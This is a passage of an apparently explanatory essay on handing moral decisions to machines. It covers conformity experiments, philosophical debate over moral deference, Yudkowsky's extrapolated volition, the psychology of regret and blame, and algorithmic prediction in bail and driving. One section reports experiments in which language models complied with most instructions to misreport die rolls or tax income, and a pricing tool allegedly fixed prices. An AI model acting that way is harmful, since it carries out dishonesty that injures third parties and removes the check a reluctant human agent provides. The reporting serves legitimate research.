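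Lower scores on the researchers' index mean more conformity. The group with the actors scored 1.12, the group that heard the voice give reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard only its verdicts scored 1.56. Giving reasons clearly made the voice more influential. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons sways people about as much as a human majority does, but the estimated gap between those two groups (0.11, with a standard error of 0.15) is too imprecise to show that.

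Participants also wrote their answers down privately. Among those who heard the actors, 56 per cent of written answers differed from what they had just said aloud, compared with only 2.6 per cent among those who heard the voice give reasons. This suggests that many people pretended to agree with the actors, while those who agreed with the machine meant it.

The experiment needs repeating, partly because the paper describes its main measure confusingly. It defines the index as the distance from answers based on the control group's, so a low score would indicate independence. But interviews support the researchers' reading. People who heard verdicts without reasons tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained, while some who heard reasons said it had made the right answer clearer and that the decision was still entirely their own. Venerina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people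 followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence on them. If a few sentences of justification can persuade people to accept verdicts chosen for being unpopular, then being persuaded by a machine is weak evidence that it was right.

### Understanding against risk

Some philosophers think that the doctor should not simply take the machine's word, even if she could somehow establish that it was more reliable than she is. The best-known argument is in Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Hills describes Eleanor, who realises that eating meat raises moral questions but asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about them. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

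Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks *moral understanding*, which Hills treats as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what follows in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. Hills also thinks that acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If Eleanor gives up meat because her friend told her to, she does the right thing, but animal suffering is not one of her reasons. Hills does not object to advice, as long as the person taking it weighs it and comes to see its force for herself.

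A doctor who deferred to the machine would be in Eleanor's position. She could not tell the patient who missed out why, except that the machine had favoured someone else. If the next patient had never known that drinking could damage his kidneys, she would have to ask the machine again.

Enoch replies that the patients bear the risk of the doctor's mistakes. Suppose that she would decide 70 out of 100 such cases rightly and the machine 90. If she insists on her own judgement, she wrongs 20 more patients so that she can understand what she is doing. Enoch agrees that something is missing when a person defers on a moral question, but he thinks it self-indulgent to protect one's own moral achievement by putting other people at greater risk.

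The disagreement is easier to see with the delegation rule, (q − p)L > c, if p and q now stand for the chances of choosing rightly. Hills gives a reason to think that c, the disadvantage of handing over, is large. Enoch argues that the doctor bears c while the patients suffer L. A defender of Hills could answer that patients bear part of c too, because they have an interest in a doctor who can justify her decisions to them and who will notice when a new case is different. That is a good reason for her to keep thinking about the machine's verdict afterwards, but it hardly justifies wronging 20 people in the meantime.

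Enoch therefore has the better argument, but only when the difference in reliability is large and well established. The doctor has no good way to tell whether a machine meets that condition, which is a stronger objection to deference than the loss of understanding.

### Working from the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu try to avoid the difficulty by letting users set the standard. Their *artificial moral advisor* is a proposal for software that would work in four steps:

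1. The user tells the program her moral principles. If she cannot state any, it asks what she thinks appropriate in various situations and works out rules from her answers.
2. The program gathers the facts that matter according to those principles.
3. It ranks her options by how well each one satisfies them.
4. She decides whether to take the advice.

In their simplest example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where each bin's contents go. The program would find out and tell her which bin to use. It could also remind her, when she books a restaurant, that her partner is a vegetarian.

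Sometimes the advice will seem wrong. If a user tells the program that she wants to do the most good overall, it might advise her to give half her income to charity. She might then give a third instead, or decide that she does not believe in doing the most good overall after all. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a strength, because the program would prompt people to adjust their principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a process philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*.

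Hills should have little objection to the recycling advice. The user supplied the principle and the program supplied a fact, so she knows why she is using that bin. However, in most of the examples, as in this one, the user lacks information. The transplant doctor is instead torn between two principles, holding people responsible and treating patients equally, and does not know how to weigh them. The program could point out that she ignored smoking in a similar case last year, but it could rank the two patients only if it had weights for her principles. If it inferred those weights from her past decisions, it would repeat whatever confusion or prejudice shaped them.

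Giving users control also means that a cruel person would get advice on how to be cruel. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have a panel of moral experts build in filters, which might stop the program from advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the filters would sometimes be wrong, since stealing can be right when it saves someone from starving. They also imagine experts preparing ready-made versions, such as a Catholic adviser for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires. Users of these versions would be deferring to the experts, and would have the usual difficulty telling whether the experts deserved their trust.

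Giubilini and Savulescu do not think relativism is defensible. They see an adviser that starts from the user's principles as a first step towards more objective moral codes, and suggest that it might ideally persuade users as well as advise them. This is in tension with the proposal's respect for users' own values. A program that persuades people to change their principles needs some standard besides those principles, and the user would have no way to check that standard.

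### Working out what people would want

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed handing over far more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He distrusted any list of moral principles programmers might write, including his own, because humanity could be stuck with their mistakes for ever. He suggested that the AI begin by working out what people would want if they were wiser.

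He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. In fact it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. To extrapolate a person's volition is to work out what he would choose under better conditions. The AI would do this for everyone, roughly as follows:

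1. It predicts what each person would want if he knew more and thought faster.
2. It corrects for the kind of person he wishes he were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include killing Steve.
3. It predicts how people would influence one another as they developed, since nobody's values grow in isolation.
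4. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree. This is not a majority vote, because a firm preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.
5. It asks whether people would want this procedure at all. If not, it replaces the procedure with whatever they would prefer, or shuts down.

Yudkowsky defines three warning signs for the process. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's volition is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. It should also need much more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something they would regret. When he published,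 Yudkowsky already had doubts about the rules for weighing agreement, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

The proposal does not depend on moral realism. If there is a moral truth that everyone would accept on hearing the argument for it, the extrapolation should find it, and if there is none, the AI can still work from people's wishes. The proposal also goes further than substituted judgement. The program at the father's bedside predicts what he would have decided as he was, while an extrapolation would predict his decision if he had been better informed and closer to the person he wanted to be.

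One difficulty is that knowledge can change what people want as well as how they pursue it. The essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. If learning turned the first man into someone like the second, it is unclear why the second man's wishes should count as what the first really wanted. Yudkowsky accepts that a person could develop in several directions and that the different resulting versions would probably design different AIs. He replies that the AI should keep options open wherever the outcome is unpredictable. But if people's values branch in this way on most moral questions, the AI could answer few of them.

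Another difficulty is that somebody has to make moral choices when designing the starting procedure, including what counts as thinking better and whose development to predict. Yudkowsky replies that the programmers need only get close enough for the procedure to correct itself. But a seriously flawed procedure might wrongly predict that people would approve of it.

Checking is hardest here. Yudkowsky defines a person's long-distance volition as one that person would find incomprehensible, so the person could neither confirm it nor understand the reasons for it. Yudkowsky would not let people override one another on this basis. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he says, a friend should leave it there, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks AI requires different precautions. That may be so if the AI predicts well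 and has no tendency to interfere, but Fred would have to take both on trust.

### Whom people would let decide

When people think about AI moral judgement in advance, they are warier of it than the conformity experiment might suggest. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company trying to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to make sure it followed them, while the other half read that it needed someone to define the standards. Everyone then rated whether an AI or a man called Everett would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers favouring the AI.

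The average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for setting the standards. People objected less to an AI that applied moral rules than to one that made them, but on average they leaned towards Everett in both roles. This difference between the roles fits Alrawashdeh's distinction between derivative and original decisions. Among those who considered compliance, 35 per cent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent in the other group. More than half of those who considered setting the standards said moral questions need a human being.

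In four other experiments, people preferred companies that used an AI to check compliance. For example, 299 people rated a bank at 5.24 out of 7 when an AI did the checking and 4.21 when an executive did. But they had read that the bank paid its executives according to profits, which gave them a reason to distrust the executive. Nyilasy and colleagues believe that suspicion of human motives explains the preference. If so, the AI's advantage should have disappeared in one experiment when they told some participants that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics, but this did not remove it.

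The machine's role also mattered in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that separated an adviser's verdict from its reasoning. A questionnaire showed which values each of 121 participants ranked higher. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether a parent should take a promotion or keep more time for the children, with replies from three chatbots. If a participant put caring for others above achievement, the first chatbot recommended family time because being present is a way of caring. The second also recommended family time, but because saying no now would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help the parent care for the children.

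When participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked the third kind, which shared their values but not their supposed verdict, 40 per cent of the time. They picked the first kind 31 per cent of the time and the second 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a different verdict that starts from what they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the chatbot that was supposed to oppose them. The experiment also didn't test whether people would follow the advice of the chatbot they chose.

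The preference disappeared when participants chose chatbots for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or dealing with an apology. They refused all three chatbots in 12 per cent of cases when the chatbot would only advise, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The third of participants who ranked one value furthest above its rival refused help with drafting 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who ranked the two most evenly. If that pattern holds in larger samples, the people most willing to let a chatbot write for them may be those whose values give them the least basis for judging what it writes.

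## Escaping the burden of choosing: regret, guilt and blame

People also hand over choices they know enough to make themselves. Suppose the daughter is nearly certain that her father would have refused further treatment. She would learn little from the program, but she may still want it to decide so that she won't be the one who ended his life.

She might dread several things about deciding. *Anticipated regret* is the expectation that she will later wish she had chosen differently. *Guilt* is the feeling of having done wrong, and people can feel it about a death they brought about even when they are sure they chose well. *Fear of blame* is fear of how other people will react. If doctors could prove afterwards that her father would never have woken, she would have little to regret but might still feel guilty. She could also feel regret and guilt without fearing her brother's blame, if he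 could never find out who had decided.

In the delegation rule, relief from these feelings can make c, the cost of handing over, negative. But she gets the relief, while her father bears most of the loss if the program is wrong.

### Why freedom might be hard to bear

In *The Concept of Anxiety* (1844), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard distinguished anxiety from fear. Fear has a definite object, such as a dog that might bite, while anxiety comes from realising what one is free to do. He compared it to the dizziness of someone looking down into an abyss. He thought anxiety both attracts and repels people, so he would expect the daughter to want both to keep the decision and to be rid of it. He would not have advised her to avoid the feeling, because he believed people mature by learning to live with it. A character in *Either/Or* (1843) compares a person putting off a choice to a captain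 who hesitates while his ship keeps moving, and warns that if the person waits too long, others will have chosen for him.

The Grand Inquisitor in Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880) takes a much more favourable view of escaping choice, though Dostoevsky did not agree with him. In a story told by Ivan Karamazov, Christ returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition, and the Inquisitor has him arrested. The Inquisitor accuses Christ of asking too much of people by leaving them free to choose between good and evil. He says most people long to hand that freedom to someone, and that the Church has taken it from them out of kindness, along with responsibility for their sins. If he is right, people will gladly give up hard choices and be happier afterwards, as long as they believe in whoever takes over, but the few who rule them will be unhappy.

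Jean-Paul Sartre denied that people could escape a choice by handing it to someone else. In a 1945 lecture, published as *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he described a student who had asked him during the German occupation of France whether to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose. Asking someone else would still have been a choice, because the student would have picked the adviser, and anyone who goes to a priest in the Resistance has a good idea of what the priest will say. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre called it *bad faith* when people hide their freedom from themselves, for instance by acting as though their job left them no choice. He would expect someone who handed a decision to a program to tell herself that she wasn't responsible for it, while knowing at some level that she was.

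The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm offered a social explanation in *Escape from Freedom* (1941), written after he emigrated from Nazi Germany. He argued that modern people had broken free of the ties that once fixed their place in society, but that this had left many isolated and powerless. Some escaped by submitting to a leader, and others by conforming so completely that they mistook other people's expectations for their own wishes. Fromm would therefore expect lonely and powerless people to give up their choices most readily, whereas he thought that people with love and meaningful work could bear to be free. His conformists would feel no relief, because they would not notice that they had given anything up.

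In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, suggested that people sometimes want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision. They may leave it to chance, to superiors whose policies they cannot challenge, or to a machine that they don't fully understand but assume to be objective. His examples include castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks, so that each soldier can hope his shot was harmless. Wiener's account implies that people will be most eager to delegate when the possible outcome is terrible, and that a machine nobody understands may suit them better than a transparent one. He admitted that the motive is hard to establish in any particular case.

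These writers disagree about whether handing over a choice brings real relief. The Inquisitor promises that it does, Kierkegaard would expect mixed feelings, and Sartre thinks the relief depends on a lie. Psychologists have since collected some evidence, mostly about handing choices to other people rather than to machines.

### Regret

*Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) reports eight experiments on who delegates and why. In one, 366 students could choose a free pair of earphones or let the experimenter choose for them. When the options were two similar pairs of earbuds, 28 per cent let the experimenter choose, compared with only 11 per cent when the options were earbuds and over-the-head headphones, a choice other students had rated as easier.

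Steffel and Williams tested whether people delegate because they expect someone else to choose better. They asked 403 people to imagine renting one of two foreign films while out with a friend. When the friend had seen both films, 79 per cent wanted the friend to choose if the choice was difficult, and 57 per cent if it was easy. When the friend had seen neither, the figures were 54 and 30 per cent. Participants were more willing to delegate to a friend who knew the films, but more than half would still have delegated a difficult choice to one who didn't.

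They also expected to feel less responsible. In a pilot study, people imagined disliking an ice cream that either they or the server had chosen. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had chosen the flavour and 4.52 if the server had. Their ratings of the server's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27, so they thought delegating would shift some of the responsibility but leave them with the larger share.

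Steffel and Williams believe anticipated regret explains the pattern. They distinguish it from anticipated disappointment, which people can feel about a bad outcome whoever caused it. In an experiment with 823 participants, again about ice cream, only anticipated regret directly predicted a preference for delegating, but its part in the effect was small. Making the options similar raised the preference for delegating by an estimated 0.18 to 0.41 points on a seven-point scale just because the choice felt harder. Each of the two routes through regret added at most 0.04 points. People may delegate hard choices mainly because making them is unpleasant, whether or not they expect to regret the result.

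The stakes mattered less than Wiener might have expected. When 815 people imagined choosing a new doctor, 44 per cent delegated a difficult choice and 29 per cent an easy one. Whether they would be bound by the choice for a year made no clear difference. But an inconvenient doctor is a minor problem, and Wiener was writing about choices that could kill people.

### Guilt after the death of a child

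The best evidence about terrible choices comes from parents whose newborn babies died after doctors withdrew or limited life support. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed interviews with parents in nine American and ten French cases in *Tragic Choices*. In the American hospitals, parents had to decide whether to stop treatment. In the French hospitals, doctors decided and took the parents' consent for granted. The researchers first contacted the parents two or three months after the baby's death.

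Guilt and self-blame were common among the American parents. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Another kept asking herself whether her son would still be alive if the doctors had left him on the ventilator. None of the French parents expressed guilt, even indirectly. One French mother said she had no regrets about making the decision because she hadn't made it. The interviews came from a larger study of intensive care for newborns, Orfali and Gordon's *Autonomy Gone Awry*, which also found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with a death.

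The American parents felt this guilt even though many had little real control. Doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when a baby was already close to death, but the parents experienced the offer as a choice between life and death. By contrast, one of Wiener's soldiers may have fired the fatal shot and still feel innocent. In both cases, guilt depends on what people believe they caused.

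The two groups also differed in other ways that could have affected how parents grieved. American parents saw medical teams change more often and had less confidence in their doctors. French doctors tended to say less about the alternatives. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. If they withdrew her ventilator, she would certainly die. If they continued, she had a 40 per cent chance of dying and would be severely disabled if she survived. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to make the choice or to read that the doctors had made it. The students then rated from 1 to 9 how nervous, upset, unhappy, distressed, concerned and guilty they felt. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how sad they felt.

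| What the doctors did | Average distress when the student chose | Average distress when the doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Explained both options; those who chose for the parents withdrew treatment | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Withdrew treatment without mentioning the alternative | (7.35, as above) | 7.53 |
| Explained both options; those who chose for the parents continued treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| Explained both options, in a repeat of the first comparison | 7.42 | 6.40 |
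| Explained both options but added that withdrawal was the only sensible course | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Students who had to choose usually felt worse, even though in the first experiment they were more confident that the best decision had been made (6.77 against 5.59 when informed parents left it to the doctors). Doubt about the choice therefore cannot easily explain their distress. But the distress score combines several feelings, so it is only indirect evidence of guilt. When the doctors failed to mention the alternative, students who did not choose felt no better than those who did, which suggests that people who give up a decision still want to know what it involved.

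Botti and colleagues think students in the last comparison felt less like the cause of Julie's death because the doctors had told them there was nothing else to do. The figures support only part of this explanation. Distress fell by about 0.6 points among students who chose, but it rose by about 0.5 points among those who did not, and nobody has a good explanation for the rise. If the explanation is right for the students who chose, the daughter might feel better after a confident recommendation from the program even if she made the final decision herself.

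The students were as ambivalent as Kierkegaard would have expected. In the first experiment, those who had to choose rated their liking for the experience at 1.60 out of 9, but their preference for leaving the choice to the doctors averaged only 2.74. Students whose doctors chose liked their position much better (6.54, if they knew both options), but they were also more interested in swapping (4.76). Like the students, the real parents had mixed feelings, whereas the Inquisitor's subjects do not want their freedom back. Several French parents were glad the doctors had decided, but others felt that the doctors should not have done so alone.

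Students imagining a fictional baby are a poor substitute for bereaved parents, and the interviews cover only 19 cases, but the two kinds of evidence agree. They give some support to people like the philosopher John Danaher, who count relief from such choices as a benefit of handing them to machines, although everyone in these studies handed them to doctors.

### Fear of blame

People have more reason to fear blame when a choice affects someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes experiments that Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published in 2016. Participants were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves.

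In one experiment, participants imagined choosing from a list of unappealing hotels. Some were booking for themselves, some for a boss who would know who had chosen, and some for a boss who would not. More people delegated the choice when the boss would know, so fear of blame mattered. But even those whose boss would not know delegated more than those booking for themselves. This suggests they also disliked being responsible for another person's bad trip, a feeling closer to guilt.

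Participants avoided delegating when they would still be officially responsible for the outcome. They also avoided passing choices to junior colleagues, because they expected to be blamed anyway. Machines have no official position and cannot take the blame as an office manager can, so an employee who fears her boss may gain nothing by letting software choose the hotel unless the company has told everyone to use it. She could then point to both a machine and a superior, which are two of the excuses on Wiener's list.

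In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) used a game with real money to test fear of punishment as a motive for delegating. One player could divide a sum fairly or unfairly, or pass the decision to a second player. The two would earn equal amounts under either division, so the first player had no financial reason to delegate. In some versions of the game, a player on the losing side could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. People who received an unfair share directed most of their punishment at whoever had made the final choice, and first players delegated far more often when punishment was possible. Some may have felt no guilt and delegated only to protect their earnings.

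Politicians face something like this game when any decision will anger one group of voters or another. In a large survey experiment, Dynes and Fox (2020) found that elected municipal officials were more likely to delegate or delay a decision when it divided two groups they needed at the next election. Both tactics make it harder for voters to see what an official contributed to the outcome. An official can use them for this purpose even when certain of the right policy.

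### Cheating without giving the order

Guilt also stops people from doing things that would profit them. If delegating makes guilt easier to avoid, people may behave worse through a machine than in person. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments.

They began with a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so lying could gain a participant at most 25 cents.

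The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it for them in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for the program, others chose data to train it on, and others set its goal.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who cheated at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported the ten rolls | 5% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 25% |
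| Training data | Chose a set of example reports that were honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 85% |

In a second experiment, 596 people could choose whether to use the machine, while another 205 had to report the rolls themselves. About half of those with a choice used the machine, whichever method the researchers offered, and they cheated at about the same rates as in the first experiment.

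Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the *moral cost* of lying, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one. Someone who turns the dial towards profit only says what she wants, and the program works out which rolls to misreport. She gets the money without ordering any particular lie. If challenged, she can say she didn't know exactly what the program would do.

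The same thing could happen in business, where a manager can tell pricing software to maximise profit without telling it to fix prices, and may prefer not to ask how it is raising them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of a rental platform's software that was sold as a way to maximise profit and allegedly ended up fixing prices unlawfully.

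The figure of 85 per cent is open to doubt because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so people who set it at random would have seemed to cheat about 86 per cent of the time. People who chose at random among the three sets of training data would have seemed to cheat 67 per cent of the time. Someone who set the dial one notch away from accuracy might also have intended a compromise rather than a lie. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages, because the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead.

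The explanation is less certain than the pattern. Köbis and colleagues had not predicted that cheating would rise from 5 to 25 per cent when people wrote rules, which required them to spell out every lie. They also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. Another possible explanation is that participants saw a profit setting on the dial and assumed the people who built it thought that setting was acceptable to use. An experiment could test this by offering a vague goal that does not suggest profit.

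A later experiment in the same paper provides some evidence for this possibility. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language and could be as vague as they liked. By their own account, only about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with rules, though independent readers judged that 40 per cent did. Participants wrote one set of instructions for a person and another for a machine, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more.

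### Who obeys

The researchers had 975 other people carry out these instructions, offering a bonus for doing what the writer intended, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a language model. When the writer wanted every roll reported as a six, 42 per cent of people and 93 per cent of GPT-4's responses complied, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. People and machines both followed honest instructions almost every time.

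Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. This time, participants wanted machines to declare slightly less on average than they wanted people to declare for them, 82.9 per cent of income compared with 85.0 per cent. When participants wanted to declare nothing, GPT-4 complied 61 per cent of the time and people complied 26 per cent of the time.

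But people were no more likely than GPT-4 to refuse outright. Both declared the full income in 35 per cent of these cases. 39 per cent of people cheated only partly, while GPT-4 did so just 4 per cent of the time and otherwise either obeyed fully or did not cheat at all. A person who receives a dishonest order may therefore limit the damage by carrying out only part of it.

Three other models behaved much like GPT-4 in the die-roll task. Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 per cent. The researchers then added warnings, either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's message. A reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message. But few people who want to cheat would add such a ban, and a company would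 have to write a new one for every kind of dishonesty. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the rates may differ now. An employee who balks at a dishonest order gives her employer a chance to reconsider, and the experiments still show how delegating to a machine can remove that safeguard.

Delegating to machines can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, and found more cooperation when players let artificial agents act for them. An agent that follows a fixed plan can keep a player from backing out halfway. The paper also cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to share money through human agents tended to choose the agents who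 gave least. Together, these results suggest that delegation helps people carry out their aims, whatever those are, and that selfish people can use human agents for this as well as machines.

### People who would rather not let a machine decide

Even if choosing is unpleasant, people do not necessarily welcome machines that take over moral decisions. In the nine studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants objected to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. The objection seemed to rest partly on the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce this aversion, for example by limiting machines to advice, but found it hard to eliminate.

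Most of Bigman and Gray's participants were judging how other people's decisions should be made, so they had no painful choice of their own to escape. Their aversion to machines making such decisions is compatible with a strong wish to delegate among the people who have to make them. A patient may want a human to decide about her treatment, while the doctor who has to decide would be glad to let a machine do it.

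That cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl's *Rage Against the Machine* (2018) did have something to delegate, a task whose result affected a third party, and they were reluctant to give it to a machine. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained their reluctance. Observers were also critical of those who did use the machine, so a person who delegates to avoid blame may be blamed more.

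Köbis and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to delegate. After trying the die-roll or tax task themselves and delegating it to both people and machines, 74 per cent of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves in future. The tasks were dull and the stakes were low, so participants had little guilt or regret to escape. Delegating did give them a chance to make money by having a person or machine cheat for them, but most did not want to delegate again.

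A better explanation may be that delegating is itself a decision. Botti and colleagues suggest this is why students who hated choosing still did not want to give the choice to the doctors. A mother who asks a doctor to decide about her baby may feel guilty about having asked. The French parents never had to ask, and they do not seem to have felt that they had made a choice, though Sartre would say that they remained free to object.

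The same could be true of the daughter. If the hospital asks whether she wants the program to decide, she has to choose between deciding about her father's life and refusing to, and she may feel guilty either way. If the hospital makes the program a strong default, she may feel much less guilt, because the managers have taken that choice away from her. But the strong default also gives her less chance to correct a mistake.

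## The argument from human error

Some people would hand decisions to machines because they think humans make too many mistakes. Their argument has three premises.

1. People err often, and in predictable ways.
2. A machine errs less at the same task.
3. Fewer errors is what matters.

Anyone who accepts all three should let the machine decide. The argument resembles the delegation rule but is simpler, because it leaves out the drawbacks of handing over the decision. Its supporters usually apply it to a whole class of decisions, such as driving or reading X-rays, rather than to one person's choice.

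### What counts as an error

An error is a gap between a decision and some standard, so nobody can count errors without first choosing a standard. Suppose a doctor estimates how long her patients will live, and each lives six months. If she always says eight months, her estimates have a *bias*, because they miss in the same direction every time. If she says three months on Monday and nine on Friday for patients with identical records, her estimates show *random scatter*, even if they are right on average. If her patients wanted to know how long they would be well enough to live at home, she has the *wrong aim*, even if she predicts every death to the day.

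Statisticians combine bias and scatter in the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation. A doctor whose estimates run two months high on average, with a standard deviation of three months, scores 2² + 3² = 13. Averaging the independent estimates of many such doctors would remove nearly all the scatter, but the score would never fall below 4 because their shared two-month bias would remain. A fixed formula has no scatter of this kind because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but it can still be biased. The score also measures only the distance from a target that somebody chose, so it can be low even when the target is wrong.

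### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as which students would do badly or which parolees would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues did the same with 136 studies. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, experts were in 8, and the other 65 were roughly tied. So a formula seldom does worse than an expert, but it does clearly better only about half the time.

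Some of the advantage comes from consistency alone. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg derived a formula for how each of 29 psychologists weighed the scores on a personality test when deciding whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they were based on. The formulas contained no knowledge that the psychologists lacked, so the gain must have come from removing inconsistency from their judgments.

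In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied machine learning to bail decisions. Judges in New York City decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail, and the law there requires them to consider the risk that a defendant will not return to court. Using about 758,000 such cases, the researchers estimated that a program could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

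The hard part was finding out when the judges had been wrong. Researchers can see whether a released defendant comes back to court, but they can't check what would have happened if the program had released someone whom a judge jailed. Suppose two young men have identical files, but only one man's whole family has come to court. A judge who notices this may release him and jail the other. A program trained on the released man's good behaviour will wrongly rate both men as safe to release.

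Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by comparing judges. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the program choose the riskiest of them to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The lenient judges had released everyone the program left free, so court records showed what those people did. The program did better than the stricter judges. The study's main figures need a further assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same predicted risk. Banks and employers face a similar problem, since they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done.

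### Driverless cars

With cars, researchers can see the outcome whether a person or a machine is driving, but people and companies report crashes differently. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, drivers leave around half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, unreported. Until 2025, companies had to tell the regulator even when a car scraped its underside entering a car park.

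To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reviewed the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving or were not really crashes, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported 159 of these to the police. In 64 of those, the car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and had nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million miles without a driver, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

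Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It shows 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| All areas, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
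| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco, Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

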